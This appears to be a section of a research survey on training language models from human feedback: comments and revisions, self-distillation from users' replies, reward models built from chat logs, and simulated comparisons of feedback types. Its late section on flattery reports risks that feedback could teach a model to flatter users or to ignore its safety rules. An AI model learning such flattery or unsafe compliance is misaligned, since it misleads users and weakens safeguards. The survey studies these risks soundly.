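| Fine-tuning on revised summaries, then best of 64 | 50.8% | 339 |

Comparisons gave a better result than comments in a third of the time, but the test was uneven because the reward model selected from 64 summaries while the fine-tuned models produced one each. The last two rows are easier to compare, since both use the same reward model. Selecting from summaries written by the model trained on revisions, instead of by an existing instruction-tuned model, raised the win rate by 5.7 points, so comments and comparisons seem to contribute different information.

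The comments accounted for only part of the improvement in the revised summaries. People preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a comment. With the comment, this rose to 63.9%, and picking the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%.

In this method, each comment produces one training example. Ye and Benton instead use reviews to train a proxy that can grade any number of new outputs, which makes better use of an expert's limited time. But at three minutes each, the 3,000 reviews that began their smallest fine-tuning run would still take a person 150 hours, and reviewing a 1,000-word story takes longer than commenting on a short summary.

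Another way to reuse comments is to train a model to write them. Scheurer and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning GPT-3 to produce both the comment and the revision, but the win rate dropped to 26.1%. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) reports more success with a 40-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on at most 1,000 human critiques and revisions. The model's revisions of ChatGPT's responses beat the originals 56.6% of the time, and 65.9% after five rounds.

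Training with very few comments has given inconsistent results. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 with only 100 comments in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), which used the first version of the revision method. The resulting model's summaries beat those by Reddit users 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, compared with 35% for the instruction-tuned model that had written the original summaries. In the 2023 study, GPT-3 fine-tuned with 100 comments did worse than an instruction-tuned model. The researchers wrote the 2022 comments themselves and often spelled out what the summary should include, whereas the 2023 comments came from many hired annotators and varied much more.

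## Learning from critiques and users' replies by self-distillation

Ye and Benton used written reviews to train a reward model, so the policy received each judgment as a number. A policy can also learn from the text directly, without a score. If the tenant responds to reply B with "You didn't say I need it this week," most current models will write a better email on the second try. Self-distillation makes this improvement last by recording how the tenant's message shifts the model's output probabilities, then training the model to make the same shift without seeing the message.

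*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders methods of training on verbal feedback by how much they compress it. Methods that compress it least give the model the full critique as input during training, while those that compress it most use preference labels, which reduce the critique to a single number.

### The model in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) apply self-distillation to ordinary chat logs in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), uses training examples that each consist of the conversation so far $x$, the model's response $y$ and the user's next message $o$.

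The program gives the model the conversation again, this time with $o$ in the prompt and an instruction to use this future message as a guide. It doesn't ask for a new response. Instead, it computes how likely each token of the old response has become:

$$A_i = \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token without the user's message in the prompt, and $q_i$ is its probability with the message. Both are conditional on the earlier tokens of the response. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive signal and lowers it for those with a negative signal.

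In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." If the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.30, and gives it 0.03 with the objection in its context, the comma's signal is $\ln(0.03/0.30) \approx -2.3$, so training makes the model more likely to stop after "YES". If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.50 to 0.55, its signal is about +0.1. A thumbs down would have counted against the whole response, including the correct "YES".

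The same update can be derived as distillation, with the hindsight model as the teacher. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before its $i$-th token, and the bar means that training treats the hindsight model as fixed. When the policy wrote the response itself, the token signals give the gradient of this loss on average.

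The hindsight prompt doesn't include the old response, which limits what the model can learn from some replies. "I said YES or NO only" makes sense without the old response, but the model probably learns much less from "That's wrong" because it can't tell which answer the user rejected.

The size of SDPO's training signal also doesn't measure how important a complaint is. A complaint about a comma can shift a token's probability as much as one about a dangerous dose, so SDPO doesn't provide the exchange rate between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum wanted.

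### What the signal has to do with reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the signal to the user's hidden reward under two assumptions that they describe as idealized. The first is that users favor messages that bring them more reward:

$$p(o \mid x,y) \propto p(o \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}$$

The second is that the hindsight model acts like a perfect Bayesian, treating the message as evidence about which response came before it. For any two responses A and B, it multiplies the original odds by how much likelier the message is after A than after B:

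$$\frac{q_A}{q_B} = \frac{p_A}{p_B}\cdot\frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid B)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are again the probabilities without and with the message in the prompt.

If $r(x,y)$ is the average reward over the messages that users send after $y$, the average signal for a whole response is

$$r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $Z(x,y)$ is a normalizing term. In DPO, the corresponding term is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels. Here it depends on the response, so a higher signal need not mean a higher reward.

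Suppose, for example, that the model writes A and B equally often, and that users thank it for A 90% of the time and for B 10% of the time, and otherwise complain. A perfect Bayesian who reads a complaint will raise the probability that the response was B from 0.5 to 0.9. B then gets a signal of +0.59, although users dislike it. After thanks, B's signal is −1.61. B's average signal is $0.9 \times 0.59 - 0.1 \times 1.61 \approx 0.37$, exactly the same as A's.

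Under the two assumptions, no response can have a negative average signal. But real complaints produce negative signals, as in the water example. The method therefore seems to work because the model follows the user's message as an instruction, which the second assumption doesn't describe.

### Training on real conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a collection of about 20,000 ChatGPT conversations chosen because users had expressed dissatisfaction, asked for corrections or given other feedback. About 6,000 ended after one response, so they had no user reply to learn from. The other 14,000 provided about 50,000 interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the update only approximates SDPO on the policy's own text.

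The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a length-corrected win rate judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The two columns after IFEval are the two parts of a newer version of Arena-Hard. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
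| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts, which are mainly mathematics and code. The team chose the learning rate using Qwen3-4B, which may have helped that model. Many of the other changes are a point or less, and the table has no margins of error.

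Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged responses halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9, so SDPO's gains don't come from imitating older models. A more informative control would run SDPO with each user's reply attached to the wrong conversation. If the scores still rose, the content of the replies would matter less than it appears to.

Choosing conversations that contained feedback helped. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B scored only 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

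### Simulated users and irrelevant replies

The personalization tests used language models to play users with specified tastes. One simulated user wanted concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 it won over 95%. It also matched or outperformed the original model when the original had a description of the user in its prompt. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted to the new ones.

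In a longer run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in a row, with 500 interactions for each. It kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones.

These simulated users were unusually helpful because they replied to every response, commented only on the chosen preference and never changed the subject. The same model played the user and judged the results, with instructions to ignore factual accuracy. The experiment shows that SDPO can learn quickly from consistent feedback, but feedback from real users is much less consistent.

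Two later systems also use the user's next message to personalize models. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) combines a judgment of how well the response went with guidance on how to change it, and adapted to simulated users in about 10 sessions. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) keeps a list of hypotheses about the user and gives the model this list both with and without the user's next message.

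Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at the signals in 24 example interactions. In one, the user asked for a more formal version of an email, and the words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" got strongly negative signals. In another, the user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", and the signals were close to zero throughout. Unrelated messages occasionally gave weakly positive signals. These results are encouraging, but 24 examples are too few to estimate how often an unrelated message causes a harmful update.

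### Critiques combined with a reward

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, keep the score and add written critiques. The model attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again. Training aims to improve the first attempt, because users usually want a good answer without having to criticize a bad one.

Their self-distillation method trains the model to produce the revised answer $y_1$ from the original prompt alone. The update is

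$$\big(R(x,y_1) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the revision and $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts are correct, $b$ is 0.25, so a correct revision has a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.

A common alternative for $b$ is the average reward of the revisions, but if all eight revisions are correct, every weight is then zero and the model learns nothing from them. When each revision has a 95% chance of being correct, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight.

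SDPO, by contrast, only rescores the tokens of the old response. Song and colleagues' method can teach the model an answer it would almost never have found without the critique, but it needs a reward to distinguish good revisions from bad ones.

Their second method trains the model to predict the critique $c$ of answer $y$ by adding $-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,y)$ to the loss. On a puzzle that the model solves 6% of the time, the other 94% of attempts all get a reward of zero, but each still comes with a critique to predict. The trained model can also critique its own answers after deployment, which improved them further for a few rounds.

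The learner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table compares first attempts after training, without critiques. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Its two-attempt version received the same kind of critiques but used them only as part of the prompt. In Knights and Knaves, the solver has to work out who is lying.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
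|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

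Both methods more than doubled GRPO's accuracy on two of the three puzzles. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, and a 3-point difference on AIME24 amounts to only one of its 30 problems. Both methods also beat Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to improve text without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning only on correct revisions, which is close to Scheurer and colleagues' approach, did worse than self-distillation.

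When the team replaced each critique with a statement of whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse, so the details in the critiques helped. But the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, nearly 30 times as many as the learner, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge of the answers. An ordinary user's reply would rarely contain as much of that knowledge.

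Self-distillation also doesn't always beat training on reward alone. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, point out that SDPO never trains the model to read feedback better, so the feedback helps less as the policy improves. Their method also trains this skill, and it beat both SDPO and reward-only training on science and programming. Reward-only training still did best on difficult mathematics and when starting from a base model. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that GRPO generalized better than SDPO, whose performance dropped when the training data changed from one stage to the next. In those experiments, the hindsight model received a correct solution instead of a user's reply.

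### Turning replies into labels

A developer can also use replies to train a reward model. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 replies, 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model sorted WildChat replies into five levels of satisfaction, and the researchers dropped the neutral level. This left about 186,000 examples scored from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

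The reward model estimates the chance that satisfaction exceeds each level and adds these up:

$$R(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\text{satisfaction} > k \mid x,y)$$

With chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. As with ratings, the scale is the same for every prompt. But the score measures satisfaction, and a user who doesn't notice a dangerous error may be fully satisfied.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, lower than seven of the eight other reward models tested, which typically learn from preference pairs. It beat all eight on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style can make the wrong answer look attractive (69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the next best). The researchers then used it to choose pairs for DPO from a Llama model's new responses. The Llama model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM,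 one of the other reward models.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead turns users' replies into pairs for DPO. The model uses the reply to rewrite its response, and the rewrite is preferred over the original. Training with simulated users who pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

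### Evidence that replies are a noisy signal

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got much less from users' replies. They took responses that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer again, once using the complaint and once using only the original request. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 answers of each kind.

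| Source of conversations and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Complaints usually helped on MT-Bench's short questions but lowered all four WildBench scores. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that learning to guess unstated wishes makes a model follow clear requests less closely. For example, if a tenant mentions a baby only in the second message, the new email may include the baby, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to add details that nobody gave it.

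SDPO should be less prone to this problem, because it rescores the old response rather than training on a rewritten one. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since they use different methods and baselines. But Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't compare SDPO with fresh answers from a stronger model, the baseline that complaints failed to beat on WildBench.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the problem is how researchers measure improvement. They had models revise 1,000 responses from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

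They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and asked a stronger Gemini model which revision was better. It chose the revision made with feedback 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the time for Qwen. Models apparently have trouble recognizing improvements that they couldn't have made without help, so studies that use model judges could miss real gains.

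The argument is stronger for artificial errors than for real complaints. When the researchers inserted errors into good answers, so that they knew what needed fixing, human and automatic verdicts on whether a revision fixed the error agreed well (chance-corrected agreement of 0.81). On real conversations, agreement was only 0.24. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train on the revisions they tested, so the harm that Liu and colleagues found in training remains unexplained.

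Some replies are useful for one person but misleading as general lessons. A user who asks for a pasta recipe may add that it should be vegan, which doesn't make the original recipe bad. In the same study, a model judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each reply into parts. Corrections change the model's default behavior through self-distillation, and optional preferences train a separate add-on that determines when to apply them. The method ignores unrelated requests.

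### Silence, mistakes and flattery

A tenant who gets a good email may send it and leave. SDPO learns nothing from that, because it needs a next message. Jin and colleagues classified 1.25% of user messages in WildChat as praise, compared with 26.5% in which users tried again with some feedback. After the fifth message, such repeated attempts made up 83% of what users wrote. Much of the training data can therefore come from a few long, frustrating conversations, and very little from successful ones.

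To recover some of the missing approval, Peng and colleagues counted engaged follow-up questions as positive. They also changed the label of about 12,000 neutral replies to positive because they were close to positive replies on the same subject. These labels are guesses about what users thought, but removing the relabeled examples made the reward model less accurate on most kinds of prompt.

Users can also be wrong. If the tenant falsely insists that the law gives landlords 24 hours to repair heating, the hindsight prompt tells the model to use that claim as a guide. SDPO doesn't check the claim, and the simulated users gave feedback only on style.

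In the WildReward experiments, a few unjustified complaints badly skewed a reward model. Some users had objected when a model rightly refused a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such objections, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without the corrections, their 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy at favoring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. When requests were harmless, its accuracy at favoring helpful answers rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so the uncorrected labels had led it to score refusals lower in general.

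Praise is no safer to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and some users praised a model for ignoring its safety rules, to encourage it to continue. Users could also train a model to flatter them. One of the simulated users disliked empty praise, and SDPO trained the model to use less of it. The same mechanism could teach the model to use more with a user who enjoys flattery.

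Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could steer a model toward unsafe behavior over many conversations, and suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt. Jin and colleagues discard a rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original. This filter can block some harmful requests, but it makes the result depend on how the reward model scores responses.

### Human effort and consent

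None of these studies compares replies or critiques with pairwise labels at equal human effort. Kleine Buening and colleagues have no pairwise baseline, and models wrote all of Song and colleagues' critiques. Peng and colleagues come closest by comparing their reward model with others trained on preference pairs, but these reward models also differ in size, architecture and amount of data.

Equal effort is also hard to define because users write replies for their own purposes, so the developer pays nothing extra for their time. A useful test would be to pay people to compare two responses at each point in the same 14,000 conversations and record how many hours of labeling it took to match SDPO. Real users would have to judge the results, given the doubts about model judges.

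Users' conversations can contain private information. WildChat offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs, but a developer training on everyday use would need to tell users and get their consent, as Kleine Buening and colleagues recommend. The privacy risk also depends on the training method. SDPO adjusts the probabilities of the model's own words, whereas training the model to predict feedback would teach it to reproduce what users wrote, including any names, addresses or medical details.

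## Six kinds of feedback tested in the same environments

Most of the studies described so far test one or two kinds of feedback, and each uses its own task, model and baseline, so their results don't show whether a correction is more useful than a rating. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares agents trained on six kinds of feedback in the same ten environments, with the same number of labels of each kind. The environments simulate robots and cars, and a program supplied all the labels.

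### One formula for many kinds of feedback

A developer who wants to fit one reward to several kinds of feedback needs a common account of how each depends on the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide one by treating feedback of any kind as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A second ingredient, the grounding function $\psi$, turns each option into behavior that the reward can score. The person chooses option $c$ with probability

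$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\kappa = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\kappa$ grows the person almost always picks the best.

| Feedback | Options | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: A is better than B | A and B | $e^{\kappa r(A)} / \big(e^{\kappa r(A)} + e^{\kappa r(B)}\big)$ |
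| Correction: edit $e$ to reply B | Every edit $e'$ the person could make | $e^{\kappa r(B+e)} / \sum_{e'} e^{\kappa r(B+e')}$ |
| Demonstration: email $D$ | Every email $y$ the person could write | $e^{\kappa r(D)} / \sum_{y} e^{\kappa r(y)}$ |

The first row is the Bradley-Terry model. For a correction, $\psi$ turns the edit into the edited email. In the other two rows, $\psi$ changes nothing.

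Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and only five emails are possible. The tenant's own email scores 3, reply A scores 2, reply B with the deadline added scores 2, reply B scores 1, and reply B without its greeting scores 0. The tenant prefers A to B with probability 0.73. If she can add the deadline to B, cut its greeting or change nothing, she adds the deadline with probability 0.67. She writes her own email with probability 0.52.

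If the three labels are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply to about 0.25. A reward that scored all five emails equally would give $1/2 \times 1/3 \times 1/5 \approx 0.03$. Together, the labels favor the first reward by a factor of almost eight, and the calculation doesn't require anyone to choose how many comparisons a demonstration should count for.

The formula's weak point is that the researcher has to guess the set of options unless the person saw them. If the tenant never thought of mentioning her sick child, the omission still counts as evidence that she didn't want to mention it. The grounding can be uncertain too. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so a thumbs down may only mean that the person expected better.

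### The six types

One common scheme for classifying feedback separates explicit feedback, which people give on purpose, from implicit feedback, such as facial expressions. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and describes feedback along nine dimensions, which concern the person, the interface and the model. It also lists seven measures of feedback quality.

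The 2025 experiments cover six explicit types of feedback, which form three pairs. A comparison is the relative version of a rating, a correction is the relative version of a demonstration, and a descriptive preference is the relative version of a description. In the table, a segment is up to 50 consecutive steps of an agent's behavior.

| Type | What the tenant might give | How the program produced it |
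|---|---|---|
| Rating | "Reply B is a 6 out of 10" | Sorted segments into ten bands by total reward |
| Comparison | "A is better than B" | Chose the segment with more reward, skipping near-ties |
| Demonstration | The email she would have sent | Ran an expert policy from a saved starting point |
| Correction | Reply B with the deadline added | Paired a segment with a better one by an expert |
| Description | "Stating a deadline is worth 8" | Gave the average reward of a cluster of similar moments |
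| Descriptive preference | "A deadline matters more than a greeting" | Compared the averages of two clusters |

Six of the environments have simulated robots that walk, run or swim, one has a robot arm, and three are driving tasks. The segments came from agents at 20 stages of training, so they ranged from clumsy to skilled. Each dataset had 10,000 segments or clusters, and the team generated five datasets of each type.

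The team trained reward models on ratings and descriptions using squared error, and on the other feedback types using the Bradley-Terry loss. For demonstrations, they used random behavior as the loser in each pair, a much smaller set of alternatives than Jeon and colleagues' formula assumes. They then trained a new agent on each reward model and measured the true reward the agent earned.

### Results with perfect labels

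Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, but demonstrations beat them in Swimmer, where a jointed robot must swim forward. Other types matched or outperformed comparisons across the environments. In three of the ten environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback performed as well as the experts. In others, including Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, they fell well short of agents trained on the true reward.

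Descriptions probably succeeded in large part because of how the program made them. With 10,000 segments of 50 steps, each cluster contains about 50 moments on average. A rating gives one number from 1 to 10 for 50 consecutive steps, and the reward model has to infer which steps account for it. A description gives the exact average reward of about 50 similar moments, which largely removes the credit assignment problem. Ten thousand such labels nearly specify the true reward function. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect. Taken literally, their version would require a person to score an average of joint positions and speeds.

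Demonstrations and corrections used the same expert behavior and differed only in what the program paired it with. For demonstrations, random behavior worked better as the losing side of the pair than other imperfect behavior did. A strong contrast seems to have helped, as with the wide-gap pairs in the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments.

The team also measured how well each learned reward correlated with the true one. In the six locomotion tasks, the correlation was high for most feedback types and lower for demonstrations and corrections. But it predicted the agents' performance poorly. In Humanoid, agents came close to the experts even where the correlation was low, and in Ant they fell short although it was high. A correlation averages over all the behavior in the test data, while training pushes a policy toward whatever behavior the learned reward scores highest.

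### Noise and smaller datasets

To simulate mistakes, the program added random noise to the underlying rewards before producing the labels. Descriptions were the most robust to this noise. It had a large effect on them only in Swimmer, where it seems to have improved the agents' performance. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons deviated more from the true rewards. Moderate noise sometimes also improved agents trained on other types of feedback, particularly corrections. The researchers suspect that it kept the reward model from learning too much from nearly equal pairs.

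This ranking depends on what counts as the same amount of noise for different types of feedback. The program added noise to demonstrations by slightly shifting the recorded positions and actions, whereas a person who demonstrates badly makes a mistake and then has to continue from wherever it led.

With fewer labels, comparisons still worked relatively well, while ratings and descriptions did noticeably worse. Metz and colleagues caution that the smaller datasets reused rating bands and clusters computed from the full ones, which may have affected ratings and descriptions in particular. Still, descriptions may not keep the lead they had with 10,000 labels when only a few hundred are available.

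### Combining the types

Metz and colleagues combined all six types by putting the reward models' predictions on a common scale and averaging them. The average did as well as the best single type in HalfCheetah, a running robot, but no better than a typical single type in Walker2d. In an earlier HalfCheetah test with five types, every pair that excluded corrections did better than either of its types alone.

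Averaging combines the feedback types only after each reward model has produced its own estimate. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead fits one reward to all the labels at once, multiplying probabilities as in Jeon and colleagues' approach. It uses comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, which record when a supervisor halted the agent. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is that of a policy trained on the true reward. Every column but the last uses a total of 256 labels in LunarLander and 64 elsewhere. The last column uses three to nine times as many.

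| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four | All four, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid, sparse reward | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 | 52.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with trap | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
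| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 112.4 | 93.5 |

The paper's main results are in the last column, where each type adds its own labels to the total. When the total number of labels was fixed, using all four types never clearly beat the best single type, and in two of the grids it did worse. The scores in the first two grids have standard errors of up to 12 points, so only large differences there are meaningful. One pair of types scored 99.1 in the grid with a cliff, so a well-chosen combination can help a lot. But splitting a small number of labels among four types can leave too few of the most useful type.

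Fitting one reward jointly worked much better than averaging separate ones. With the larger label sets, it scored 100.0 in the grid with a cliff and 95.3 in the grid with a trap, while averaging scored 54.9 and 47.3.

Using several types of feedback also gave some protection against bad labels. In the first two grids, the joint method kept at least 90% of its score when Baur and colleagues corrupted only the comparisons, only the ratings or only the stops. When they corrupted the demonstrations, it kept 38% in one grid and 50% in the other.

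### What unlimited comparisons could show

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the right answer should choose examples. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure how many possible rewards remain after a learner rules out those that conflict with the labels. They prove that unlimited error-free comparisons leave fewer possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. This seems at first to contradict the finding that other types of feedback can match comparisons.

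The result follows almost directly from the definitions. A demonstration shows the best behavior from one starting point, so it implies a preference for that behavior over every alternative from the same start. A developer could have collected each of those preferences as a comparison. Comparisons can also rank two mediocre options, which demonstrations can't.

The proof allows comparisons between any two trajectories (sequences of states and actions), including those with different starting points. For a language model, the starting point is the prompt, and labelers normally compare responses to the same prompt. Under the paper's definitions, unlimited corrections cover every pair with the same starting point, so same-prompt comparisons would leave exactly as many possible rewards as corrections do. To do better, labelers would have to compare responses to different prompts, such as a good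 email to a landlord and a mediocre medical answer. Whitfill and Slocum showed that same-prompt labels leave out this kind of information.

### What one label is worth

Unlimited data also makes it hard to see how much each label contributes. Suppose 1,000 emails are possible and the tenant writes the best one. If the tenant makes no errors, that demonstration implies 999 preferences. Ranking all 1,000 emails would take at least $\log_2(1000!) \approx 8{,}530$ pairwise comparisons.

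Larian and colleagues compared types of labels in a grid world with two features, using between 1 and 20 randomly drawn labels of one type at a time. Demonstrations ruled out more possible rewards than any other type at every budget, and a single demonstration ruled out most of them. Comparisons came close only with 15 or more labels, while corrections and emergency stops always ruled out far fewer.

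These budgets count labels rather than the time needed to produce them. Wu and colleagues' workers took about as long to write one answer as to make 15 comparisons. If the same ratio held in the grid world, one demonstration would take as long as 15 comparisons and narrow down the rewards by a roughly similar amount. This is only an illustration, since the times come from a different task and the simulated labels contain no mistakes.

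Choosing labels well can matter more than choosing the type of feedback. In a maze with lava, policies trained on comparisons of random paths did worse than policies trained on emergency stops. Two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched, whereas the stops came just before the agent stepped into it. When an algorithm that knew the true reward picked both the mazes and the labels, every type of feedback led to nearly perfect behavior in new mazes.

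Jeon and colleagues let a program choose between demonstrations and comparisons at each step, picking whichever would rule out more possible rewards. In their grid worlds, the program did best by asking for demonstrations first, when it knew little, and comparisons later, to refine the reward. Standard language model training also uses demonstrations before comparisons, but the demonstrations train the policy instead of the reward.

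### What the simulations leave out

A simulated expert can demonstrate anything without human effort. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people could recognize a backflip but could not have demonstrated one by controlling the robot's joints. Results for equal numbers of labels are therefore a poor guide to results for equal hours of work, and for some tasks people may be unable to provide one type of feedback at all.

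A single program produced all the simulated ratings, so they also avoid the main weakness of human ratings, which is that people use the same scale differently, as the experts in Chinese painting did. The errors in the noise experiments were random, so the results don't cover habits that labelers share, such as preferring longer answers. Metz and colleagues add that their noise mostly flips close comparisons and may underrepresent mistakes such as misclicks, which affect easy pairs too.

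It is also unclear how well results from control tasks apply to language models. The robots' true reward is a sum over steps, so scoring a single moment makes sense, but a sentence in an email may be good or bad only because of what comes later. Each agent also learns only one task, so nobody has to compare one prompt with another. And the reward models were trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model has already learned concepts such as deadlines and may need far fewer examples to interpret a description such as a rubric criterion. The six types could easily rank differently for text. The problem with averaging rewards on different scales seems more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the task.

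### Tests with people

Studies with people are smaller and usually compare two types of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a 45-minute session in which each participant gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons for five rewards. The researchers knew these rewards, so they could estimate $\kappa$ separately for each type of feedback instead of assuming it. The demonstrations involved time pressure, so a person who compared reliably could still demonstrate unreliably.

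The best type of feedback seems to depend on the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes three relevant studies. One found that people usually preferred re-ranking a robot's options when it had many possible actions, and making small improvements to its path when the task was complex. Another found that language taught complex concepts better than demonstrations did. The third suggests that instructions are more efficient for short tasks and descriptions for longer ones. These findings fit the mixed results in simulation, though none of the three studies covers all six types.

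Human labels may work nearly as well as simulated ones in some cases. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), agents trained on ratings from eight people performed only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, even though people often gave different ratings to segments with similar true rewards.

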